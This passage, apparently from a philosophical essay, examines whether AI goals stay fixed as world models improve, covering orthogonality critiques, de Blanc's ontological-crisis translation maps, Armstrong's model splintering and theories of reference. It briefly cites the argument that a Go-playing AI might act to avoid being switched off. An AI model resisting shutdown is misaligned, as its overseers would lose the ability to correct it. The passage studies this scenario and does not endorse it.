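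Totschnig doesn't need all three, since he thinks the AI would change its goal even if values come from its own will. But he does need something like internalism, applied to the judgment "my goal has no basis" instead of "my goal is wrong". It is also hard to see why an AI would change its goal if values come from its own will, because winning at Go might already be what it wills.

The argument from meaning avoids this dispute. The route planner does not represent any reason to save fuel, but its goal still became ambiguous.

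Totschnig suspects that his opponents picture future AI as similar to today's machines, which have narrow world models and blindly carry out whatever task people give them. Segerdahl (2022), writing on a research-ethics blog, also questions the alternative of picturing AI as having human general intelligence. He says people who do this are still projecting an image of themselves onto AI, and he asks whether that is a meaningful thing to aim for.

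### Two kinds of intelligence

Perhaps the two sides are talking about different kinds of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of achieving given goals, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reflect on the goal. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon class Legg and Hutter's definition and AIXI as instrumental intelligence. They accept the orthogonality thesis for this kind of intelligence, but think it would need substantial new arguments to be credible for general intelligence.

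Müller and Cannon use the distinction to criticise the standard argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. For a Go program to be that dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. If it can realise that, why couldn't it also realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal? They think any line between these two thoughts is arbitrary.

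Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would accept only the first. To an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the second thought is false. A highly intelligent agent is good at rejecting falsehoods. He thinks that all intelligence is instrumental, and that our readiness to change our goals may come from confusion about what we want.

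A defender of orthogonality could take a weaker position than Häggström's by accepting the distinction and claiming only that instrumental intelligence can be combined with any goal. The argument from validity wouldn't apply to this position, because an agent with purely instrumental intelligence doesn't ask what justifies its goal.

The argument from meaning still applies to an agent that never questions its goal, because that agent still has reason to replace its concepts with better ones. Müller and Cannon say that orthogonality depends on people giving the system an objective that remains stable however intelligent it becomes. But an objective could be stable in the sense that nobody edits it, while the agent's world model changes so much that it no longer includes what the objective refers to.

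### Taylor's argument from ontological change

In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that intelligence and utility functions will be correlated because both are linked to an agent's ontology. She compares an ontology to a database schema, which specifies what kinds of records a database can hold. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies. An agent's ontology in turn affects which utility functions are natural for it, because the most straightforward way to define a utility function is to choose an ontology and assign numbers to states described in it. This version of the objection doesn't depend on interpreting words or on asking what justifies a goal.

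Taylor suggests that paperclips are most relevant to agents of roughly human intelligence. A far simpler agent has no concept of a paperclip, while a far more intelligent one may find paperclips an unnatural category in its picture of the world. The more intelligent agent could still pursue them if it had a good way to translate between its new ontology and the old one. Taylor doubts that a satisfactory translation exists, though she says she would change her mind if someone found one. This is one of several arguments for her obliqueness thesis, which holds that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge as intelligence increases and values that are independent of intelligence.

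Her main target is Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality, which is roughly claim (c), that no goal is harder to combine with capability than another. She takes it to imply that the code for an agent is about as complex as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, give or take a constant. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 lines of code for learning and planning, and 50 lines for a goal that fits its current ontology, for a total of 10,050. If a goal from an older ontology also takes 50 lines, but the agent needs another 2,000 to translate it, the total is 12,050, so that goal is harder to combine with the same intelligence.

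One reply is that the translation is just part of the difficulty of achieving the goal, which claim (c) sets aside. The people Yudkowsky's aliens pay to make paperclips would also have to work out what counts as one. But if they were unsure about some object, they could offer it to the aliens and see whether they got paid. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask. It could keep a copy of its old world model and consult it, but the old model can't classify cases it can't represent. So at least some of the difficulty seems to come from having the goal, as Taylor's argument requires.

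### Goals as signs

An essay on the forum LessWrong uses semiotics, the theory of signs, to reach a stronger conclusion. Its author treats a goal as a sign inside the agent, with a meaning that comes from its relations to other signs. Any new knowledge the agent can use in its plans adds to those relations and so changes what the goal means.

The main example is an AI that has learned to find a yellow cheese in a video-game maze. A simple version of this AI represents the cheese as a colour and shape somewhere in the maze. A superintelligent version understands that the maze is part of a game in a larger world. If the cheese disappeared, this version might plan to get the cheese back by creating a new virtual environment, and it would think of the cheese as a digital asset. The author concludes that very intelligent agents cannot have very simple goals.

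One reader suggested describing both versions' goals from a fixed human perspective. The smarter AI would then have a richer conception of the cheese, but not necessarily a different goal. The author answered that the human perspective is just another way of expressing the goal, with the associations that people have at one moment.

This answer makes goals change far too easily. The route planner would get a new goal every time it learned that a bridge had flooded. A grandmaster understands checkmate much more richly than a beginner does, but they agree about which positions are checkmate, and both try to reach one when they play. Premise 3 requires the agent to change its mind about which outcomes satisfy the goal, but the essay mostly shows that the agent will have more thoughts about those outcomes.

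### Which of the four claims would fail?

None of these arguments undermines (a), the claim that intelligence can be defined without mentioning values. Müller and Cannon come closest, because they count reflection on goals as part of general intelligence, but even their notion doesn't specify which goals an agent has.

Totschnig's argument from meaning would defeat (d) if it is sound and reinterpreting a goal can amount to changing it. It would not defeat (b), the claim that a capable agent can have any goal, because an agent could learn a great deal and still understand a paperclip as a piece of wire with a certain shape. Totschnig's conclusion that the fear of a paperclip AI is "unfounded" therefore depends on his argument from validity, which would defeat (b), (c) and (d) for agents with general intelligence. Müller and Cannon would restrict (b) to instrumental intelligence.

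Petersen's question about useless paperclips does not by itself refute any of the four, because a goal can be vague without changing. His account of how agents fill in their goals would count against (d). Dennis's point about imperfect models would also refute (d), at least as a guarantee, even if no agent ever reinterpreted its goal.

Taylor's argument would defeat (c). It would also defeat (d) for any agent that changes its ontology and has no satisfactory way to translate its goals into the new one. She suggests that (b) might fail too if some values are incompatible with any realistic ontology, but she hasn't shown that such values exist. The semiotic essay would defeat (d) for almost any agent that learns, and (b) for simple goals.

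Most of these arguments give better support for the claim that goals can change than for any claim about where they end up. Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks at which points such paths could settle. If they could settle almost anywhere, highly intelligent agents could have almost any stable goal, even if few kept the one they started with. If they could settle at only a few points, then (b), as a claim about stable goals, would be false for all the other points.

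## What happens to a utility function when the world model is replaced?

Taylor says she would drop her argument from ontological change if someone found a satisfactory way to translate goals from an old ontology into a new one. De Blanc made an early attempt in 2011. He says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal may no longer be well-defined in its new world model, and he proposes a mathematical method for resolving such crises. The method works well on his example, but less well if the agent in that example has a different goal.

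### Four kinds of ontological shift

Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that researchers have treated ontological crises as a single problem when they are several, some much easier than others. A utility function assigns a number to each state, so one simple way to sort these crises is by what happens to the states when the world model is replaced.

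| Shift | Example | Effect on the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement: one state becomes several | Chemists find that carbon atoms come in different isotopes | One number has to cover several states |
| Merging: several states become one | The morning star and the evening star turn out to be the same planet | One state has several numbers |
| Elimination: a state corresponds to nothing | Physicists find that there is no caloric, the fluid that heat was supposed to be | A number has no state |
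| Expansion: new outcomes appear | Sailors looking for India find a new continent | A state has no number |

Refinement is often harmless. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine learns that carbon has isotopes, it can count them all as carbon and carry on as before. Refinement is harder to handle when the new states differ in a way that might matter to whoever chose the goal. The hybrid car's update was this harder kind, because two trips that each use 2 litres of petrol can now differ in how much they drain the battery.

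A utility function can become contradictory when a new world model merges two objects that the old one treated as separate. For example, if an astronomer values a photograph of the morning star at 10 and a photograph of the evening star at 0, then learns that both are Venus, a photograph of Venus is assigned both values.

Eliminating a concept from the world model can leave an agent with nothing to pursue. Pärnpuu's example of a "warrantless" goal is to locate my sister when I don't have one. Learning that I have no sister only changes a belief, since the world still contains sisters. Someone who wanted to collect caloric is in a worse position, because no possible state contains caloric under the new physics. Every state then has the same utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

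Cases don't always fit into one row. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum ontology, which may not include atoms. If the new ontology has no counterpart for atoms, the change is elimination. If atoms are patterns in something more basic, the change is closer to refinement, and somebody has to work out which patterns count as atoms.

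### De Blanc's translation map

De Blanc uses a simple type of world model called a finite state model, which has a limited number of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a table T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The reading depends only on the new state, and a table A gives the probability of each reading in each state.

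The agent starts with an ontology, O₀, and a utility function, U, over the states of O₀. It then comes to believe that a new ontology, O₁, is more accurate. De Blanc assumes that the agent's possible actions and sensor readings stay the same, because they depend on its body.

He looks for a translation map, φ, which takes each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state by translating it and looking up the old utility. This gives a new utility function, U∘φ. The map may be uncertain, in which case the agent takes an average:

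(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o|s) · U(o)

Here φ(o|s) is the probability that φ assigns to the old state o when it translates the new state s. If s translates to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the utility of s is 7.

A map φ from new states to old ones handles refinement easily, because every isotope can map to carbon. It handles merging by averaging, so the photograph of Venus might be worth 5. In elimination, no new state maps to caloric. In expansion, the new continent must still map to some mixture of old outcomes, because φ has to translate every new state.

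De Blanc sets three conditions for φ. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Second, if the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match each state to its counterpart. Third, if they have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly a perfect match. He thinks the third condition is the useful one, since two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

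To measure how good a match is, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old ontology to the new one. (He admits that the notation is fanciful, since φ⁻¹ may not be a true inverse.) He then borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, in which two systems can each simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an action will do in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back. If the maps are good, the result will be nearly the same as a prediction made directly in the new model. The same should hold when the agent starts from the old model, and the two models should also give matching sensor readings.

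De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, which indicates how badly one probability distribution does as a substitute for another. If something is certain to happen and the substitute gives it probability p, the divergence is −log p. This is 0 when p is 1, grows as p shrinks and is infinite when p is 0. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises the total:

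Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms measure how well the old model can stand in for the new one, first for the effects of actions and then for sensor readings. The last two do the same in reverse. (The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply, so this version follows his description in words.)

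He suggests that in practice a programmer could specify a utility function for one ontology and have it translated into many others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility function for every ontology on the list, but not for any others. He also calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

### The corridor

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

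Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one square short, because the corridor is longer than it expected. He looked for the best maps by hill-climbing, which starts with random numbers and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the total. Hill-climbing can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but may not be the best overall, and different runs did find different solutions. The table below shows φ from the best of ten runs. The last two columns show the utilities of the five squares for two goals.

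| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 | Goal: right end | Goal: second from left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's map preserves the goal of standing at the right end, giving the last square a utility of 1 and the others 0. He tried only this goal, but we can use his map to calculate the results for others. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the five squares would get utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the agent would also value standing in the middle square, about half as much as standing in the second.

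The agent would still go to the second square if it could. But if something blocked that square, it would now head for the middle one, whereas before the discovery it had no preference among the remaining squares. It would also prefer the middle square to a 50/50 gamble between the second square and a worthless one.

If the goal in a four-square corridor is the third square from the left, it is also the second square from the right. In a five-square corridor, these are different squares. De Blanc's map gives the second from the right a utility of 1 and the third from the left 0.496. This would disappoint a programmer who meant "third from the left", but the method can't take that into account because names are irrelevant under the first condition.

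The end squares do better because the sensors identify them. At the right end the sensors always read "right end". If φ translated this square into the old right end only half the time, it would predict the correct reading with probability one half, which would increase the total. If φ never did so, the penalty would be infinite. The three squares in between all give the same reading, so there is no such penalty for mixing them up.

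Only the effects of moving can distinguish the inner squares. The second square is one step from the left end in both corridors, so it translates perfectly. The middle of the five squares is two steps from each end, unlike any square in the old corridor. It is as far from the left end as the old third square and as far from the right end as the old second square, so φ splits it almost equally between them.

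Even the best pair of maps gives some poor predictions. An agent that moves right from the second of the five squares is certain to reach the middle one, but the detour through the old model gives this result a probability of only 0.283 and makes the fourth square much more likely. De Blanc says that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the end squares, but in his figures the middle square comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time.

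A distortion like this could be hard to notice. Pärnpuu reproduces Armstrong's table ranking the ways an ontological crisis might damage a utility function. Armstrong considered adding a lot of noise the most dangerous, because people would struggle to detect the change. The corridor agent's problem is much milder, but anyone who watched it walk to the second square would think its goal was unchanged.

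### Who chooses the measure of distortion?

De Blanc's corridor is similar to Taylor's example of a difficult translation. Someone believes that a house has certain rooms connected in a certain way, then discovers that it has more rooms, connected differently. They have to stretch the old floor plan in some places and squash it in others to line it up with the new one.

Taylor says that, ideally, the new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail. The translation would then preserve the old structure exactly, as it does when we divide carbon into isotopes. But she thinks the great changes in physics were not like that, so translating between theories warps the structure somewhat. We could choose a measure of the warping and look for the translation that minimizes it. She asks why anyone should think the measure is a good one, and suspects that choosing it is more like having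 a preference than following a rule of rationality.

The corridor shows how much can depend on the measure. Suppose we count how many predictions a pair of maps gets right instead of using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two corridors have nine squares in total, and each square requires three predictions, two for moves and one for the sensor reading, which makes 27. The best possible score is 23, but more than one pair of maps achieves it. One of these pairs treats only the fifth square as the old right end. Another treats both the fourth and the fifth that way, so an agent using it would value stopping at the fourth square as much as reaching the fifth.

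De Blanc's measure rules out the second of these pairs. The pair predicts that the sensors will read "right end" in the fourth square, which never happens, so its penalty is infinite. That is a good reason to reject the pair if sensor readings matter most. But someone who cared more about the effects of moving might prefer it, because it correctly predicts 15 of the 18 moves, compared with 14 for the other pair. The world model doesn't determine which kind of mistake is worse.

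This supports Taylor's suspicion, though only for cases where reasonable measures disagree. If every plausible measure gave the same translation of a goal, the choice of measure wouldn't matter much. Nobody has shown how often the measures would agree with a realistic world model, and this may depend partly on whether intelligent systems tend to learn similar concepts.

### Detecting ambiguity

De Blanc's method produces a single best translation even when several candidates are good. Armstrong has proposed that an agent should look for disagreements between such candidates. He calls it "model splintering" when concepts that work in one world model stop working in the next.

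He adapts an example of Yudkowsky's in which a machine sorts objects into "rubes" (red, smooth cubes) and "bleggs" (blue, furry eggs). Suppose the machine's first model includes only colour, and it gets a reward for every red object. A better model also includes texture and shape. The reward could then be for red objects, smooth objects, cubes, or some weighted combination. All these versions reward the same objects as long as the features occur together. But when a red, furry cube arrives, some versions reward it and others don't, so the reward function has splintered.

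Armstrong suggests that an agent should become cautious at this point or ask a human what to do. A corridor agent whose goal was to stand in the third square could notice that "third from the left" and "second from the right" no longer described the same square, and ask which its programmer meant. That seems better than choosing with a formula, and it is what a good human assistant would do if unsure what you wanted.

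Deciding which versions of the reward the agent should consider is difficult. "Red objects, except for the one that arrived this morning" fits all the earlier data, and if versions like this count, every change to the model will splinter every reward. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" versions, roughly those with a simple description. But a description that is simple in one set of features may be complicated in another. Armstrong points out that a new feature could record either the temperature or how far it is from normal, and that the choice matters a great deal. So this approach, like de Blanc's, depends on a choice that the facts don't determine.

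The order in which the agent learns things can also matter. Suppose every red object in training was a cube, but colour and shape vary independently in the outside world. An agent that knows only about colour could leave training and keep counting red objects. If it then learns about shape, it will be sure its goal is to count red objects. An agent that leaves training and learns about shape at the same time can't tell whether it was trained to count red objects or cubes. Armstrong concludes that an agent should always compare its new model with the one it had in training, rather than with the most recent one. Otherwise its goal could drift through a series of small steps, none of which seems ambiguous.

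In later work, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman call the task of extending a concept from one world model to another "concept extrapolation", or "value extrapolation" when the concept is a goal or a value. These names help distinguish the problem from its solution, but an agent still needs a way to choose among the possible extensions.

### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky addresses that choice in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website he set up to explain AI safety. His rule is that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value what it consists of in the same way.

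Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and wouldn't be satisfied with only feeling warm. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people might conclude that heat doesn't exist and despair of finding any warmth. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that fast-moving particles *are* heat, and keep preferring summer to winter.

This is sensible advice when the new theory has an obvious counterpart for the old concept. Yudkowsky recognises that the advice is less clear when a concept divides. For example, people who had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers as a kind of warmth would discover that peppers and fireplaces are hot for different reasons. He leaves open whether they would go on valuing both or decide that they had only ever cared about fireplaces.

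He also considers people who believed that heat was caloric and decided that they valued caloric. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, it seems better for them to go back to their original feelings about warmth and connect those to the correct theory than to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. That would mean treating their belief that caloric is valuable as an error that grew out of their mistake about heat.

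People can keep valuing warmth when their theory of heat changes because they had feelings about warmth before they had a theory. A machine with a utility function written in terms of caloric might have no earlier basis for redefining its goal. It could try to work out what its programmers wanted, but it would then be preserving their goal rather than the one in its code.

Arbital's article presents the rule as a claim about what we should do, not a prediction about what agents will do. Yudkowsky compares an agent that has stopped caring about warmth with an agent that cares about moving particles in the way it once cared about warmth. Both are consistent, and neither wants to become like the other, so a confused agent that only wants to be consistent has no reason to become one rather than the other. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the intuition that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing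 nothing.

That intuition is enough for many humans. But an agent designer who relies on the rule has to build it in, or build in something that leads to it, because intelligence and consistency don't guarantee it. This counts against (d), the claim that an agent's goal stays the same as its capability grows, if (d) is supposed to hold automatically. It does not show that designers could never make it hold.

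### Outcomes nobody had thought of

Expansion raises a different problem, because a new outcome may not resemble any old state. De Blanc's map still has to translate it. The utility of a new state is always an average of old utilities, so it can't be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. For example, a corridor agent could never discover a square that it liked more than the one it was already looking for.

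Economists have studied expansion as "growing awareness". In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) discuss Columbus, who could have considered reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a new continent. They ask how beliefs and preferences should change after such a discovery.

In this framework, a state specifies which consequence each available action would have, so two actions with two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a new consequence expands the ontology by adding states. A third consequence would add five states to the original four, for a total of nine. Discovering a new action instead refines the ontology by dividing the existing states, so a third action would split each of the original four in two, giving eight.

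Beliefs follow a rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. When an agent adds new possibilities, it gives them some probability and reduces the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the agent instead rules out some possibilities and increases the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Suppose a captain thinks a voyage has a 30% chance of reaching India, a 50% chance of turning back and a 20% chance of shipwreck. If he then gives reaching an unknown continent a 40% chance, the other figures fall to 18%, 30% and 12%, which keeps their ratios the same. The theory doesn't determine how much probability he should give the new continent.

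Under an axiom called invariant risk preferences, the captain's ranking of gambles over the old consequences stays the same after the discovery. Karni and Vierø prove that his new utility function then extends the old one. It assigns the same numbers to the old consequences, up to a choice of scale, and adds a number for the new one.

The axioms put almost no limit on the utility the captain assigns to the continent. Suppose India is worth 100, turning back 40 and shipwreck 0, so the voyage had an expected utility of 50. Staying at home is worth 45, so he would have sailed. After the discovery, the old outcomes contribute 30 to the expected utility and the continent contributes 40% of its own utility. He should now sail only if the continent is worth more than 37.5. He could value it at 0 or 1,000 without breaking the axioms, which rule out only an infinite value.

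The theory also assumes that the old utilities stay stable. In a 2012 version of *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø used a different axiom to connect preferences before and after a discovery, and motivated it by the idea that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs don't change. That is plausible for hunger and thirst, but less so for someone who prefers instant coffee to tea until they taste freshly ground coffee, and then can't stand instant. Discovering a third drink has reversed their ranking of the first two. So the theory describes how an agent with stable goals would respond to new outcomes, but it gives no evidence that capable agents have stable goals.

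It also doesn't help with every kind of shift, because the axiom about gambles applies only to consequences that appear in both the old list and the new one. If "warmth from a fire" and "warmth from a chilli" replace "warmth" on the list, the axiom doesn't constrain the value of either. An agent facing that sort of refinement still needs a translation map or a rule like Yudkowsky's.

In later work, Karni and Vierø (2014) consider people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and who assign a utility to these unknown consequences even though there may turn out not to be any. For example, a captain who refuses to leave familiar waters might assign the unknown a low utility. But it would be surprising if this attitude to the unknown in general determined how much he valued a particular continent once he had seen it.

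In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) study similar cases, which they call cases of limited awareness. They accept that becoming aware of new possibilities can change an agent's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways, and they offer counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism. But they take an agent's basic values or ends as given and say little about them.

Steele and Stefánsson's opening example shows how an end can sometimes settle the value of a new outcome. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who is deciding whether to release the moth and cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She has considered whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might become a pest itself by eating native plants. When she thinks of this, she doesn't need a new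 value to judge it, because she already wants to get rid of pests.

If her only goal had been to get rid of prickly pear, it would also have covered the new outcome, but she wouldn't have cared what happened to the native plants. The more general goal makes her respond sensibly to a possibility she had never considered, but it also leaves her more to interpret. If the moth eats a few native shrubs while clearing the cactus from thousands of farms, she still has to decide whether it is a pest.

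## Has the goal changed, or only its description?

A translation map has to match an agent's old goal with something in its new world model. But if the goal always referred to something in the world, the match may already exist. People who wanted water in 1750 didn't know that water is H₂O. Chemists later found a better description of what those people wanted, but it was still the same substance. If machines' goals work like this, an agent can learn new concepts without its goal changing, and premise 3 of the objection fails in many of the cases that look threatening.

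This reply depends on what connects a word or a concept to the things it refers to.

### Water before and after chemistry

According to descriptive theories of reference, a term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. As Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, this is a problem when scientists replace a theory, because often nothing fits the old description. The old term would then have referred to nothing, so the new theory couldn't be a better account of the same thing.

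The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) describes an extreme version, in which each term in a theory gets its reference from its connections to all the others. If the theory is false, none of its terms refer. An agent with concepts like that would lose its goal whenever it corrected its theory of physics.

In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Hilary Putnam argues against the descriptive view by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts about what each called "water". Yet Putnam holds that Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. He concludes that a speaker's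 thoughts alone do not determine what a word means.

His explanation is that we can introduce a word by pointing to a sample. "Water" then refers to anything that is the same liquid as most of the stuff around here that we call water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a lot of research. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth in 1750, he would have mistakenly called XYZ water. A chemist who rejected XYZ a century later would be correcting Oscar's mistake, not giving the word a new meaning.

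Saul Kripke had proposed a similar theory. He calls a term "rigid" if it refers to the same thing in every possible world in which it refers to anything, and Putnam extends this to substances. If water is H₂O, lakes of XYZ in another possible world contain no water. In these causal theories, later speakers borrow a word's reference from earlier ones, so they can use the word successfully even if their beliefs about what it refers to are mistaken. Hao notes that on this view gold could turn out to be green, and people who had called it a yellow metal would still have been talking about gold.

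We can apply this to goals by treating an outcome as a set of possible worlds, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) does. Suppose Oscar wants the village pond to be full of water. The outcome he wants is the set of worlds in which the pond is full of H₂O, and it was the same set before anyone knew chemistry. Learning chemistry only makes him better at telling which worlds are in that set.

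### Wanting water and wanting a drink

That doesn't follow, because what a word refers to doesn't determine what someone wants. When Oscar is thirsty, he wants a drink, and water is just the usual one. If XYZ also quenches thirst, he will happily drink it on Twin Earth, even after a chemist tells him it isn't water.

Putnam observes that most people want their wedding ring to be gold, not just to look like gold, although few of them could tell the difference. They rely on experts to do that. The causal theory accounts well for this desire, while the descriptive theory accounts better for thirst. A defender of stable goals who uses the reply therefore has to show that an agent's goal is like wanting a gold ring. We can't tell this from the wording of the goal, but we may be able to tell from how the agent treats something that fits the description but isn't the real thing.

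The causal theory also works best for substances with a hidden nature that scientists can discover. Paperclips have no such nature, so metallurgy can't settle whether Petersen's useless clips, in a world without paper, count as paperclips. The reply therefore applies poorly to the paperclip maximizer, the most famous example of a machine with a fixed goal. It applies better to a machine whose goal is diamonds, because scientists can discover what diamonds are made of and how their carbon atoms are bonded.

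Even the water example is disputed. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that the Twin Earth verdict needs Kripke's assumption that natural kinds have essences, and that this assumption is untenable given how scientists classify things. If that is right, chemists' discoveries may leave some choice about what "water" covered all along.

### Phlogiston and dephlogisticated air

Some terms turn out to refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. A purely causal theory of reference has difficulty explaining why the term failed to refer. If "phlogiston" meant whatever causes combustion, it referred to oxygen, and anyone who wanted a jar of phlogiston really wanted a jar of oxygen. That seems wrong, because phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning log, whereas oxygen combines with it.

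Hao therefore defends a hybrid theory, in which a term refers to something only if that thing caused what the speakers observed and has the causal properties they attributed to it under the conditions of their experiments. Joseph Priestley's work shows how a term in a false theory can meet both conditions. In 1774 he focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that was much better than ordinary air for breathing and burning. He named it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. His explanation was false, but candles did burn brilliantly in the gas, and his method still produces oxygen. Hao concludes that Priestley was referring to oxygen.

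Two people in 1775 could describe their goals in terms of the same false theory, one wanting a jar of dephlogisticated air and the other a jar of phlogiston. After the theory collapses, the first should still want the jar, now labeled oxygen, and the second has nothing to look for. So a goal can survive the failure of the theory used to state it.

Totschnig argues that learning can undo a goal. He asks what we should do if someone commissioned us to pursue an old goal that mentions aether, phlogiston or vital force. Nobody can achieve the goal if we read it as its authors understood it. We could instead read it as they would have understood it if they had known what we know, but then we have to work out what they would have wanted. He compares this to the long debate about how to interpret a political constitution, and says that either way the result will differ significantly from what the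 authors had in mind.

With dephlogisticated air, both readings pick out the same jar of gas. Phlogiston is harder, but there may still be a sensible answer if we know why someone cared about it. Priestley believed that our lungs give off phlogiston, and that air is fit to breathe only while it can absorb more. A nurse who wanted to clear the phlogiston from a sickroom would have wanted fresh air for her patient if she had known that phlogiston doesn't exist. Similarly, a doctor who wanted to restore people's vital force presumably wanted them to get well.

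In both examples the obsolete goal was a means to an end, and we reinterpret it by looking at that end. A final goal serves no further end, so a machine that wanted phlogiston for its own sake could not reinterpret its goal this way, and neither could one with a utility function written in terms of caloric. Totschnig's dilemma is therefore most serious for final goals, which are the only ones that matter to the orthogonality thesis.

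### Terms with more than one target

Other terms turn out to have more than one possible referent. Newtonian physicists used "mass" for what they took to be one quantity, but relativity distinguishes proper mass, which stays the same at any speed, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argues that there is no fact about which of these Newtonians meant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as saying that their word partially referred to both.

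Suppose a machine with a Newtonian world model has the goal of maximizing the mass of a certain iron ball. If the ball's proper mass is 1 kilogram, accelerating it to 60% of the speed of light would raise its relativistic mass to 1.25 kilograms but leave its proper mass unchanged. Once the machine learns about relativity, it has to decide whether to build an accelerator, but its old goal doesn't specify which kind of mass to maximize. The two quantities are almost identical at everyday speeds, so nobody watching the machine beforehand would have noticed the ambiguity.

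Thomas Kuhn drew a stronger conclusion from the same change in physics. *Meaning spaces* discusses his claim that the laws physicists derive from relativity for low speeds are not really Newton's laws, because the reference of terms like "mass" is unstable. If Kuhn is right, the machine's goal changed even for slow-moving balls. Field's view fits better with the fact that engineers who learn relativity go on weighing things as before.

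W. V. Quine thought that what a word refers to is unsettled even when nobody changes their theory. He held that if a stranger says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, no fact settles whether the word refers to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or brief stages of a rabbit's life. This is less worrying for goals than it sounds, because a hunter who catches a rabbit also catches its undetached parts.

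Donald Davidson's view is a bigger problem for the reply. He saw no need for a theory of reference, and argued that we have to work out what people believe, what they want and what their words mean all at once. Suppose a robot that used to collect only steel paperclips starts to collect plastic ones as well. It may always have wanted paperclips and just discovered that some are plastic, or it may have wanted steel paperclips before its goal changed. If beliefs and desires have only the content that the best overall interpretation of an agent gives them, and these two interpretations are equally good, there is no fact about which is right.

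There is usually more evidence. If the robot previously picked up plastic clips, inspected them and threw them away, the first interpretation looks much less plausible.

### A working test

This suggests that we can tell whether an agent's goal has changed by asking two questions about an outcome that the agent treats differently after learning something.

1. Could the agent have stated what it learned using its old concepts? If so, and if this explains the difference, it has learned a new fact about an unchanged goal.
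2. If not, how would the agent have settled a dispute about its target before it learned this? It might have compared samples, consulted an expert or checked what the thing was for. Apply that old standard using the new theory. If the standard selects one target and the agent now pursues it, the reinterpretation is faithful. If the agent pursues something else for its own sake, its values have drifted. If the standard selects several targets equally well, the test can't settle the matter.

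The standard for judging whether the goal is the same has to come from before the change, because an agent whose values have drifted will probably approve of its new goal. What the agent did is also better evidence than what it would have said after a lecture on the new theory, since a persuasive lecture might change its values.

| Earlier goal | What the agent learns | What it does next | Result |
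|---|---|---|---|
| Own a gold ring | The ring in the drawer is brass | Looks for another ring | New fact |
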